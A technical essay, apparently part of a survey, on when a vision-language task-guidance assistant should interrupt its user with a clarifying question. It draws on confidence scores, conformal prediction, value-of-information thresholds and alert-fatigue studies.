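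A stronger check changes the picture as well as the model, for instance by zooming in on the scale or waiting until the user's hand has moved. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that looked again whenever its perception score was too low. Looking again, combined with extra training on cases where the model was confident, reduced the variability of the robot's results by up to 40% and raised its success rate by up to 5%.

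The assistant can also test whether the picture influenced the answer by hiding the part of the image that should contain the evidence and running the model again on the same question. If the probabilities barely change, the model probably wasn't using that evidence. In the six examples from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, removing the relevant region left the wrong answers almost unchanged. The test catches only errors where the model doesn't use the visual evidence, and other scores in the same paper were sometimes better.

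A second look fails when the fact isn't visible, as with the water in a plain kettle, or when both looks share a fault.

### The methods compared

The table gives averages over the twelve models in the study by Seifi and colleagues. "Runs" is the number of times the model has to process each question, including the run that produces the original answer.

| Method | Runs | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, sentence answers |
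|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, low temperature | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Maximum token entropy, higher temperature | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy with graded similarity | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

A reading from a scale is a short answer, so token entropy at a higher temperature is a good choice when token probabilities are available. Combining methods worked even better. Using entropy for short answers and P(true) for longer ones, and also flagging every "UNKNOWN", gave an AUROC of 0.81 on short answers with three runs.

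Even the best scores would leave an assistant asking too often. Suppose it asks the user whenever its score is too low, so that at most 20% of the answers it does give are wrong. The models were right on about 62% of short questions, so a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have let them answer 0.62 / 0.80, or about 78%, leaving fewer than a quarter for the user. The best single method let them answer 51%, leaving about half for the user. Adjusting the scores to improve calibration did not help, because it does not change which answers score lowest.

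### Dark, blurred and missing pictures

Some confidence scores stop working when the picture is bad, which is when they matter most. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, degraded 100 food photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, and gave Qwen2-VL-2B four possible dishes for each. When the photographs were dimmed to 15% of their brightness with noise added, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the same as guessing. Its stated confidence was still 87%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.65. Its internal confidence fell by less than six points and could no longer reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

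Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence values, adjusts them all with a single constant fitted on test examples. Ferdous fitted the constant on clear photographs, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. In the follow-up study, Ferdous measured 60% accuracy for the same model under the same dimming, possibly because the prompt and scoring had changed. Ferdous also tested a larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, compressed to use less memory, and set a confidence threshold at which it answered questions about 90% of the clear photographs. With the same threshold, it answered questions about only 39% of the darkest photographs, all correctly. A compressed version of the small model did worse. Under strong glare, it answered 65% of the questions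 and got about 18% of those wrong. The figures are rough, with only 100 photographs per condition, but they show that a threshold that works in a bright kitchen may not work in a dim one. Checking the brightness before the model runs would help, because the assistant could then ask the user to turn on a light.

A model may also answer questions about an image it never received. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four open models about scenes without showing them any image. Three never said that the image was missing. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 questions about counting. A model like that, when guiding a task, might make up the number of scoops in a filter it never saw.

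In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), models declined to answer when the evidence was absent, but tried to interpret it when it was degraded or contradictory. They also struggled with hidden objects. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured what share of a model's refusals were justified and what share of the unanswerable questions it refused. No model exceeded 55% on both. If an assistant asked the user a question whenever such a model refused, at least 45% of its questions would be unnecessary, or it would miss at least 45% of the cases where it should ask.

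Some benchmarks may make it look easier than it is for a model to recognize that its perception is not good enough, because editing a picture to remove the evidence leaves traces. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the unanswerable questions in one benchmark with over 99% accuracy without being given the questions, because blank table cells marked them. The paper therefore uses a test built from unedited photographs, in which the evidence is missing for ordinary reasons.

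### A list of facts the camera cannot supply

A designer can identify in advance the facts that no picture shows, so the assistant doesn't need a confidence score for them. The designer goes through the recipe and marks each fact the assistant will need as visible, visible only on an instrument, or not visible. For pour-over coffee, the position of the filter is visible, the weight of the coffee is visible on a scale, and the time since the kettle boiled is visible only if the camera recorded it boiling. When a step depends on a fact that is not visible, the assistant ignores the model's estimate and looks for another source.

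The list takes few resources, is predictable, and prevents the worst confident guesses. But it describes a typical kitchen, so if the user owns a kettle with a digital display, an assistant that follows the list will ask for a temperature it could read. Designers can fix this by listing conditions along with the facts, such as "not visible, unless a thermometer or display is in view". A designer can also forget an entry, and the list can't reveal a smudged lens or a misread dial, so the assistant still needs a score for the facts it is supposed to see.

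### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a rule for when to ask, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model chooses a robot's next action. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one. The language model proposes four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

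The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each. KnowNo used 400.
2. For each example, compute $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$, where $\hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high value means that the model favoured something else.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the κ values from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the cutoff $\hat{q}$.
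4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the cutoff is the 341st value. Suppose that value is 0.70. The assistant then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 55% to "the water is in range", 35% to "too cool" and 10% to "too hot", two options remain and the assistant asks. If it gives 80% to "in range", only that option remains and the assistant moves on.

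The guarantee is that the set of remaining options *C* contains the correct one with at least the chosen probability:

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

This probability is an average over possible sets of examples as well as new situations. Ren and colleagues made the cutoff slightly stricter so that the success rate in new situations would be at least 1 − ε with 99% probability over the choice of the 400 examples.

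The guarantee covers all situations together, so the error rate can be higher when the assistant acts without asking. Suppose that in 100 situations the assistant acts without asking 40 times, asks 60 times, and makes 15 errors overall. All 15 errors could be among the 40 times it didn't ask, so it would be right in only 25 of those 40, or 62.5%. A designer who wants 85% accuracy when the assistant doesn't ask has to measure accuracy in those situations separately.

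It also depends on several assumptions:

- The examples and the new situations are independent draws from the same distribution. Examples from bright kitchens with glass kettles don't support a guarantee for dim kitchens with steel ones.
- The person answers correctly when asked. A user who guesses at the temperature breaks this assumption.
- The robot's description of the scene is correct. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the language model never considers it.
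- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.

Even small changes, such as new positions and orientations of objects, count as a change of distribution in *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when robots should request help. In a task with several steps, the assistant's advice also affects what it sees next, so the steps aren't independent. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by treating a whole task as one example and scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step.

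In a test with a real robot sorting toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. A robot that never asked for help completed 38%, but KnowNo asked at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. In a separate kitchen test, it needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to reach about the same planning success. The guarantee still holds with a weaker model, but the assistant asks more often. These models are several generations old, so the help rates are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use.

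Ren and colleagues considered their assumption about the scene description their main limitation. Bhatt and colleagues addressed it by applying conformal prediction to perception itself. Their system uses a set of labelled images and the model's confidence in the second most likely label for an object to estimate the probability that the most likely label is correct. They call this estimate a lower bound, but the standard guarantee requires an error rate chosen in advance, and here the error rate depends on the new image. It is therefore safer to treat the score as a signal to look again than as a guaranteed lower bound for a particular image.

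*CoFineLLM* (2025) brings conformal prediction into the planner's training. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) has a robot generate several possible movements and predict their results. A VLM then compares the results with the instruction. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to intervene, because a clearer instruction wouldn't help. In ambiguous situations, this method performed 30% better than an uncalibrated version.

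### How AIUTA decides whether to ask

KnowNo mostly handles doubt about what the user wants. AIUTA, a system for a robot searching a home, also handles doubt about what the camera shows. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, introduced both AIUTA and its task, CoIN. In CoIN, the user says only something like "Find the picture", although the home contains several pictures. The robot has no image of the right one and has to find it with as few questions as possible.

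When the robot detects a picture, AIUTA works through these steps:

1. A VLM describes the picture, and a language model writes further questions for the VLM about missing details, such as what the picture shows.
2. The language model splits the description into attributes, such as "black frame", and writes questions to check each one.
3. The VLM answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and AIUTA computes the entropy of the three probabilities. It divides this by log 3, the maximum, to get an uncertainty *u* between 0 and 1.
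4. If *u* is above 0.75, AIUTA treats the answer as uncertain, and the language model removes doubtful attributes from the description.
5. The language model scores how well the remaining description matches what the user has said about the target. At 7 or above, the robot stops, since it has probably found the picture. Below 5, it continues searching. In between, it asks the user a question and adds the answer to what it knows.

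AIUTA's uncertainty threshold is lenient. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give *u* = 0.73, so AIUTA would accept "black frame" at a probability of only 70%. That may be reasonable for describing a picture frame, but not for judging whether chicken is cooked.

Taioli and colleagues tested AIUTA in 1,649 simulated searches, with another VLM playing the user. They compared it with OVON, a system trained for navigation, and with VLFM, the navigation system AIUTA builds on, which can't ask questions.

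| Objects | AIUTA success | Questions per successful search | VLFM success | OVON success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in OVON's training | 7.42% | 1.67 | 0.36% | 8.18% |
| Same kinds, different names | 14.38% | 1.36 | 0.00% | 15.88% |
| New categories | 6.67% | 1.13 | 0.00% | 2.61% |

The success rates are low partly because the robot has to navigate an unfamiliar home. In 40 searches chosen so that the robot could detect the target, it succeeded 42.5% of the time, both with 20 human volunteers and with the simulated user. It asked the volunteers an average of 1.29 questions per successful search and the simulated user 1.10. These averages leave out failed searches, so they may understate how often the robot would ask a user questions.

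Another experiment tested self-questioning and the rule for skipping poor matches, separately and together. With neither, the robot succeeded in 9.21% of searches and asked 3.57 questions. The skip rule alone reduced the questions to 2.69 but lowered success to 8.55%. Self-questioning alone raised success to 9.87%, with 4.6 questions. With both, success rose to 14.47% and questions fell to 1.68. The skip rule was therefore much more useful when self-questioning had made the description of the scene more accurate.

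The entropy score itself did only slightly better than an existing method. On 502 questions about household images, it scored 21.12 and the existing method scored 20.45, on a measure that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for "I don't know". Always choosing the likeliest answer scored 15.94. AIUTA was also slow. It took about 26 seconds to process a detected object on a single graphics card, by which time a person pouring coffee would be nearly done, although the researchers had not optimised it for speed.

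Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, later criticised the original test for not measuring question quality separately from navigation quality. Some of its descriptions of target objects also contained invented details. Their new benchmark, QAsk-Nav, tests questions without navigation. The model sees a series of similar objects and must accept, reject or ask about each one. They also trained a small model, Light-CoNav, to label each object "not the target", "unsure" or "the target", and to ask only when unsure. It was about 70 times faster than earlier systems and did better at both asking and navigating in the new tests.

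### Why a score does not choose the source

A confidence of 60% has different implications depending on what the assistant is unsure about. If steam is covering the scale's display, the assistant can read it once the steam clears. It can't see the water temperature in a plain kettle however long it watches, and only the user knows what the second mug is for. Entropy can be the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them.

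AIUTA handles the two main kinds of doubt differently. If it is unsure about a detail in the scene, such as whether a frame is black, it drops the detail because the user can't see what the robot sees. If it is unsure about the target, it asks the user. In task guidance, the user is standing in front of the scale and can often settle doubts about the scene too, so asking can help more, but there are also more ways to waste the user's time.

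Some recent robot designs respond differently depending on the source of the doubt. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes that a robot inspect an object more closely when its detector has low confidence, and ask the user when several objects look alike or the instruction is ambiguous. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), a robot first gathers new views, then bases its question on what they show. *ProcAgent* (2026), a task-guidance system, visually confirms an event before interrupting the user about a skipped step.

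A kitchen assistant can first check whether the fact it needs is on the list of invisible facts, since looking again won't help with those. For anything else, it can take another look and compare the probabilities before and after. If a closer view of the scale raises its confidence in a reading of 23 grams from 60% to 95%, it doesn't need to ask. If its confidence is still 60% after two clear views from different angles, a third probably won't help, and it should ask the user to read the display.

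## When is a question worth the interruption?

When closer looks have not settled a reading, the assistant must decide whether the reading matters enough to interrupt the user. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, the expected loss that an answer would remove. A question is worth asking when this value exceeds the burden of the interruption.

### The value of information

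The assistant first works out how well it can do without asking. For each piece of advice *a* that it could give, it averages the loss over the possible states of the scene, θ, weighted by how likely it thinks each state is. The lowest average is its expected loss under its current beliefs *b*:

$$L(b) = \min_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\ell(\theta, a)$$

It then goes through each answer *y* that the user might give to a question *q*, updates its beliefs to $b_y$ as if it had heard that answer, and works out its expected loss again. The value of the question is the average reduction:

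$$\text{VoI}(q) = L(b) - \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, b)\, L(b_y)$$

The assistant should ask a question *q* when its value of information, VoI(*q*), is greater than *c*, the burden of asking. If no possible answer would change the assistant's advice, VoI(*q*) is zero, however unsure the assistant is.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a procedure for language models and states it in gains instead of losses. The model assigns a probability to each possible state and simulates the user's answers to several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result. It stops once no question's value exceeds its penalty.

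### The coffee water

Suppose the kettle has been standing for a while, and the assistant estimates a probability *p* that the water is below the brewing range. It can tell the user to pour or to reheat. Pouring water that is too cool spoils the cup, a loss of 10. Reheating water that was fine wastes a minute or two, a loss of 2. The right choice has no loss, and asking a question has a loss of 0.5. Only the ratios between these losses matter. Here, they mean that the user would answer up to 20 questions to avoid one spoiled cup.

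Without asking, the expected loss is 10*p* if the user pours and 2(1 − *p*) if the user reheats, and the assistant picks the smaller. A reliable answer removes that loss entirely, so the assistant should ask when

$$0.5 < \min\bigl(10p,\; 2(1-p)\bigr)$$

The first term exceeds 0.5 when *p* is above 0.05, and the second exceeds it when *p* is below 0.75, so the question is worth the interruption when *p* is between those two values.

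| Chance the water is too cool | Best advice without asking | Expected loss without asking | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Pour | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | Pour | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/6 | Either | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.50 | Reheat | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Reheat | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Reheat | 0.20 | −0.30 |

The answer is most useful at *p* = 1/6, where pouring and reheating have the same expected loss. The assistant is least certain at *p* = 1/2, but the answer is less useful there because reheating is clearly the better choice. An assistant that asked only when it was less than 80% sure would not ask at *p* = 1/6, because it would be 83% sure that the water is fine.

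The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank wrong readings below right ones, because the assistant compares *p* with fixed numbers. If it estimates *p* at 0.03 for kettles that are actually too cool 20% of the time, it will let the user pour. The real expected loss is then 2, compared with 0.5 for asking a question.

### When the answer may be wrong

The user may misremember when the kettle boiled. Suppose the answer is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the truth, and *p* is 0.2. Without asking, the assistant would advise reheating, at an expected loss of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If it asks and follows the answer, two things can go wrong:

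- The water is too cool but the user says it is fine. This happens with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and costs 10, which adds 0.2 to the expected loss.
- The water is fine but the user says it is too cool. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and costs 2, which adds 0.16.

The expected loss falls from 1.6 to 0.36, or to 0.86 when the interruption is counted, so asking is still worthwhile. At this value of *p*, it would stop being worthwhile if the user were wrong more than about 31% of the time. Errors also narrow the range of *p* in which the model should ask, from 0.05–0.75 to about 0.08–0.46 when 10% of answers are wrong.

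Users also leave things out. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played operators who held facts that a planning agent lacked, such as when a delivery vehicle had to be back. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the operators' replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. The operators were reacting to a plan, so they might leave out less when answering a direct question. Even if the coffee drinker gave no useful answer 43% of the time and a correct one otherwise, the question at *p* = 0.2 would keep 57% of its value, or 0.91, which is enough to justify the interruption. But a designer who tests questions only on simulated users will probably overestimate how much the questions help.

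### Doubts that do not affect the advice

An assistant can be unsure about many things that make no difference. If the recipe makes 8 ounces of coffee, it doesn't matter whether the mug holds 10 or 12.

Tang and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish facts that change the best plan from facts that don't. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in which an optimisation program computes whether each hidden fact changes the best plan. The researchers paired facts that mattered with similar-sounding ones that didn't. In one task, the best routes depended on when vehicle 1 returned but not on when vehicle 2 did. The four models' questions were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that mattered (39% to 52%) than facts that didn't (32% to 41%).

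The value of a fact can depend on what the assistant already knows. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on each ride did not change the best plan by itself, but it did once the other hidden facts were known. An assistant that evaluates questions one at a time can miss this, because each of two questions may look worthwhile only after the other has been answered.

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested their method, REVOIR, which uses the value of information instead. They compared it with a version that uses information gain and with a rule that keeps asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the two alternatives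 gave answers about as correct as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The simulation described the kitchen in text, so these results are evidence about asking for preferences but provide little evidence about misread scales.

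### Horvitz's two thresholds

The idea of weighing a question against both silence and action is older than language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then waited, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details itself.

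Horvitz gave each option one utility for the case where the user has the goal *G* and another for the case where they don't. With *p* as the probability of the goal, the expected utility of acting (*A*) is

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A, G) + (1-p)\,u(A, \neg G)$$

and the expected utilities of waiting and of asking have the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Asking usually lies between the other two. An unwanted question bothers the user less than an unwanted calendar window, but a user who does want the appointment would rather have it at once than answer a question first. The lines therefore cross at two thresholds. Below the first, the program does nothing. Between them it asks, and above the second it acts.

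The coffee example has the same structure, although the question is about the water instead of the user's goal. Doing nothing means letting the user pour, and acting means telling them to reheat. If *M* is the loss from missing a needed correction, *F* is the loss from a needless one, and the user's answer is reliable, the thresholds are

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{c}{M}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{c}{F}$$

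With *c* = 0.5, *M* = 10 and *F* = 2, these are the 0.05 and 0.75 found above. An answer can be worth at most *MF*/(*M* + *F*), which is 1.67 here. If *c* is higher than that, the assistant should never ask about the water.

Horvitz also described how the thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse for a user who is concentrating hard on something else, so the program should need a higher level of confidence to act. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so a lower level should be enough. Design can also make questions less disruptive. LookOut withdrew its question if the user ignored it for a while, so the user didn't have to reply to a badly judged one.

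### High stakes, irreversible steps and cheap corrections

The table applies the two thresholds to four kitchen and workshop decisions. The losses are illustrative, the answers are reliable, and each question adds 0.5 to the loss.

| Possible correction | Loss if the assistant misses it | Loss if it is needless | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reheat the water | 10 | 2 | 0.05 and 0.75 |
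| Cook the chicken longer | 100 | 5 | 0.005 and 0.90 |
| Saw a piece off the board | 1 | 20 | 0.50 and 0.975 |
| Add more milk | 0.4 | 2 | Never |

High stakes mainly lower the first threshold. Undercooked chicken can make people ill, so the assistant should ask even when it is 99% sure that the meat is done. An irreversible correction raises the second threshold. The user can trim a board that is slightly too long but can't lengthen a short one, so the assistant should be almost certain before it tells the user to saw. In the milk example, the user can taste the coffee and add more, so a question isn't worth the interruption.

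High stakes can also make an unreliable answer worthless. Suppose the chance that the chicken is undercooked is 0.4, and the user, judging by its colour, is wrong 10% of the time. If the user says it looks done, the chance that it is undercooked is still about 7%. Serving it has an expected loss of 6.9, against 4.7 for cooking it longer. The assistant would advise more cooking whatever the user said, so it should ask for a probe thermometer reading instead of asking whether the chicken looks done.

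A single confidence threshold can't follow such changes. The conformal cutoff in KnowNo, for instance, depends on a chosen error rate and ignores how much each error costs. Dong and colleagues tested their method on two guessing games with different stakes. In one, the model identified an animal, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it diagnosed a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. They compared the method with the best of several simpler rules after tuning those rules for each cost:

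| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

Which simpler rule worked best depended on the penalty for asking, while the value-of-information method needed no tuning. But that method lost to a simpler rule at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20, it would have scored better by asking nothing, which was always an option, so the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) must have overestimated the value of its questions. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

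REVOIR compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and then, if necessary, hearing from the user that the action was wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested several methods, first with users who could not correct a wrong answer and then with users who could. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR needed less clarification when users could correct it, counting both its questions and their corrections. In a physical task, the assistant can rely on correction only if the user will notice the mistake in time to undo it.

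Answering questions may make users less likely to notice an assistant's mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and had half of them answer two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Each person received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including flawed ones. The recommendations they saw also followed the preferences they had just given, so better fit may partly explain the effect. This suggests that during task guidance, a user who has just answered a question about the water may be less likely to notice that the model misread the scale.

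### Why the next question costs more

A constant cost of 0.5 means that the tenth question costs the same as the first. Dong and colleagues also use a constant cost, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The true cost probably rises, because interruptions add up and a user who has answered several pointless questions will give the next one less attention. Careless answers also reduce the value of asking.

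Much of the numerical evidence on this comes from medicine. Software in clinics and hospitals warns about drug interactions and reminds staff about tests and vaccinations. Clinicians dismiss many of these messages, a problem called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that providers overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

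Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. If the 30% drop held for each of three extra reminders, acceptance would fall to about a third of its starting level (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

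The study compared clinicians with one another, so it doesn't prove that extra reminders caused the difference, and an earlier review had found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Ancker and colleagues also looked for signs that clinicians get used to alerts, but responses to six new reminders did not decline steadily over time. The number of patient visits a clinician handled made no difference either. These results suggest that clutter and repetition are the main problems, and that an assistant should above all avoid asking for something the user has already told it.

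Other studies suggest that many interruptions do little good. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 81% of physicians felt overwhelmed by the volume of alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing some without reading them. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what they prescribed. Responses also vary with the stakes. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), one hospital's system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered its mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. Part of that gap may be because some kinds of alert are harder to bypass than others.

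Programmers behave similarly when a coding assistant asks permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and that paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A cook has usually chosen to use the assistant and may welcome a question, and answering a question is different from accepting an order about a patient. The medical and programming figures are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a kitchen.

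### A fixed limit or a rising cost

The simplest protection is to limit the number of questions per task. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) suggests limiting an alert about helping patients stop smoking to, for example, two or three appearances per visit. It advises against removing the interruption altogether, because providers responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't.

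In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions on eight language models that handled customer-service and shopping requests from simulated users. They counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

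| Limit | Attention cost saved | Task score lost (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The models kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but that figure overstates how well limits work, because a model that never asked would already have earned much of it. The last column is a fairer measure. Questions beyond the third still added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, compared with 3.5 for all questions together.

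A penalty that rises with each question can achieve a similar reduction while leaving room for important questions. Suppose the first question carries a penalty of 0.5, and each later one carries 0.25 more than the last. The penalty for the sixth is then 1.75, which is more than an answer about the coffee water can be worth, so the assistant will not ask about the water after five questions. It can still ask about the chicken, where an answer can be worth up to 4.76. An assistant with a fixed limit of three questions might use them all on the coffee before the chicken is in the pan.

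The fixed limit works even when the model's estimates are poor. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, telling models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, and a filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' method did not reduce it at all. With three GPT models under the same limit, the filter chose less valuable questions and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same demand on attention. These results suggest that the theory may be hard to put into practice, but the filter scored questions by how much they would reveal about the user's needs, so it had the weakness of information gain described above.

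An assistant can combine the two policies, using a rising penalty to choose its questions and a limit to cap their number. Zhang and colleagues did not count exchanges that the service's rules required, such as identity checks, and a kitchen assistant could exempt safety questions in the same way. They also had some agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. Under the same limits, this reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% with little loss in score.

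No single limit on questions suits every model or task. The three models that gained most from each question did best with a limit of two or three, and the other five did best with one. In a separate test, the agents did research for users who each held 2 to 20 clues. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 15.6% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. The AskStream benchmark, discussed later, tests larger limits.

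### Costs that are hard to measure

One objection is that nobody knows what numbers to put in the formula. There is no agreed measure of how bad a spoiled cup of coffee is, and a question that one user enjoys on a Sunday may irritate another user, or the same user on a Monday morning. A formula filled with invented numbers could be no better than the designer's instinct, and would look more scientific than it is.

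Researchers can measure some of these costs. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) interrupted people at different points in a task and recorded how long they took to resume it. That delay depends on when the question comes, so the cost varies even for one person. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* system occasionally asked computer users how interruptible they were, then learned to predict the cost of interrupting each user from that user's activity. A drawback of this method is that it has to interrupt people to collect its data.

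Annoyance also depends on whether a question seems necessary. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of judgements. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted these judgements much better than their length did. But the annotators were reading transcripts, and someone doing a task with wet hands might mind a long question more.

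Users can also set the balance themselves. LookOut let them enter their own utilities or choose the two thresholds directly. A kitchen assistant could offer a setting from "ask rarely" to "check everything" and convert it into a penalty for asking.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that receives the penalty for asking a question as part of its input. It learned to ask when the expected gain in accuracy exceeded the penalty, and it adapted to penalties that had not appeared in its training. Models that only had the penalties explained in their instructions did not adapt properly, even when they reasoned step by step first. Berant and colleagues left open how to infer the right penalty from a user's behaviour.

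A rough estimate of the loss from interrupting the user is often enough. In the coffee example at *p* = 0.2, with a user who answers reliably, asking is the better choice whether that loss is 0.1 or 1.5. The exact value matters only near a threshold, where a wrong choice loses little because asking and not asking have almost the same expected loss. Errors in the larger losses are more dangerous. If a designer sets the loss from undercooked chicken at 10 when it should be 100, the first threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.05. The assistant will then stay silent when there is a 4% chance that the chicken is undercooked, accepting an expected loss of 4 to avoid an interruption with a loss of 0.5.

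## When should the question come, and how should it be worded?

A question worth asking can still come at a bad moment. If the assistant asks about the water before the kettle has boiled, the user has nothing to report yet, and if it asks after the user has poured the water, the answer comes too late to fix the drink. The most detailed study of how human guides choose the moment is FLUID, the November 2026 framework by Zhao and colleagues, which supplied the categories of guide speech described earlier.

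### The window for a remark

Zhao and colleagues annotated their WTaG and HoloAssist sessions in four layers. The table shows these layers for one remark from a WTaG session in which a cook picked up a fork for a job that needed a knife.

| Layer | What it records | Entry for this remark |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | The role of each turn and what it is about | A correction about a tool |
| Action and state | What the user does, when, and whether it fits the task | Grabs a fork, 81.20 to 83.80 seconds, a deviation |
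| Trigger link | The evidence that prompted the remark, and whether the user needed it | The grab, an error, so the remark is necessary |
| Timing | The period in which the remark is useful | 81.20, 82.84 and 85.38 seconds |

The timing layer has three anchors for a remark that the user did not prompt:

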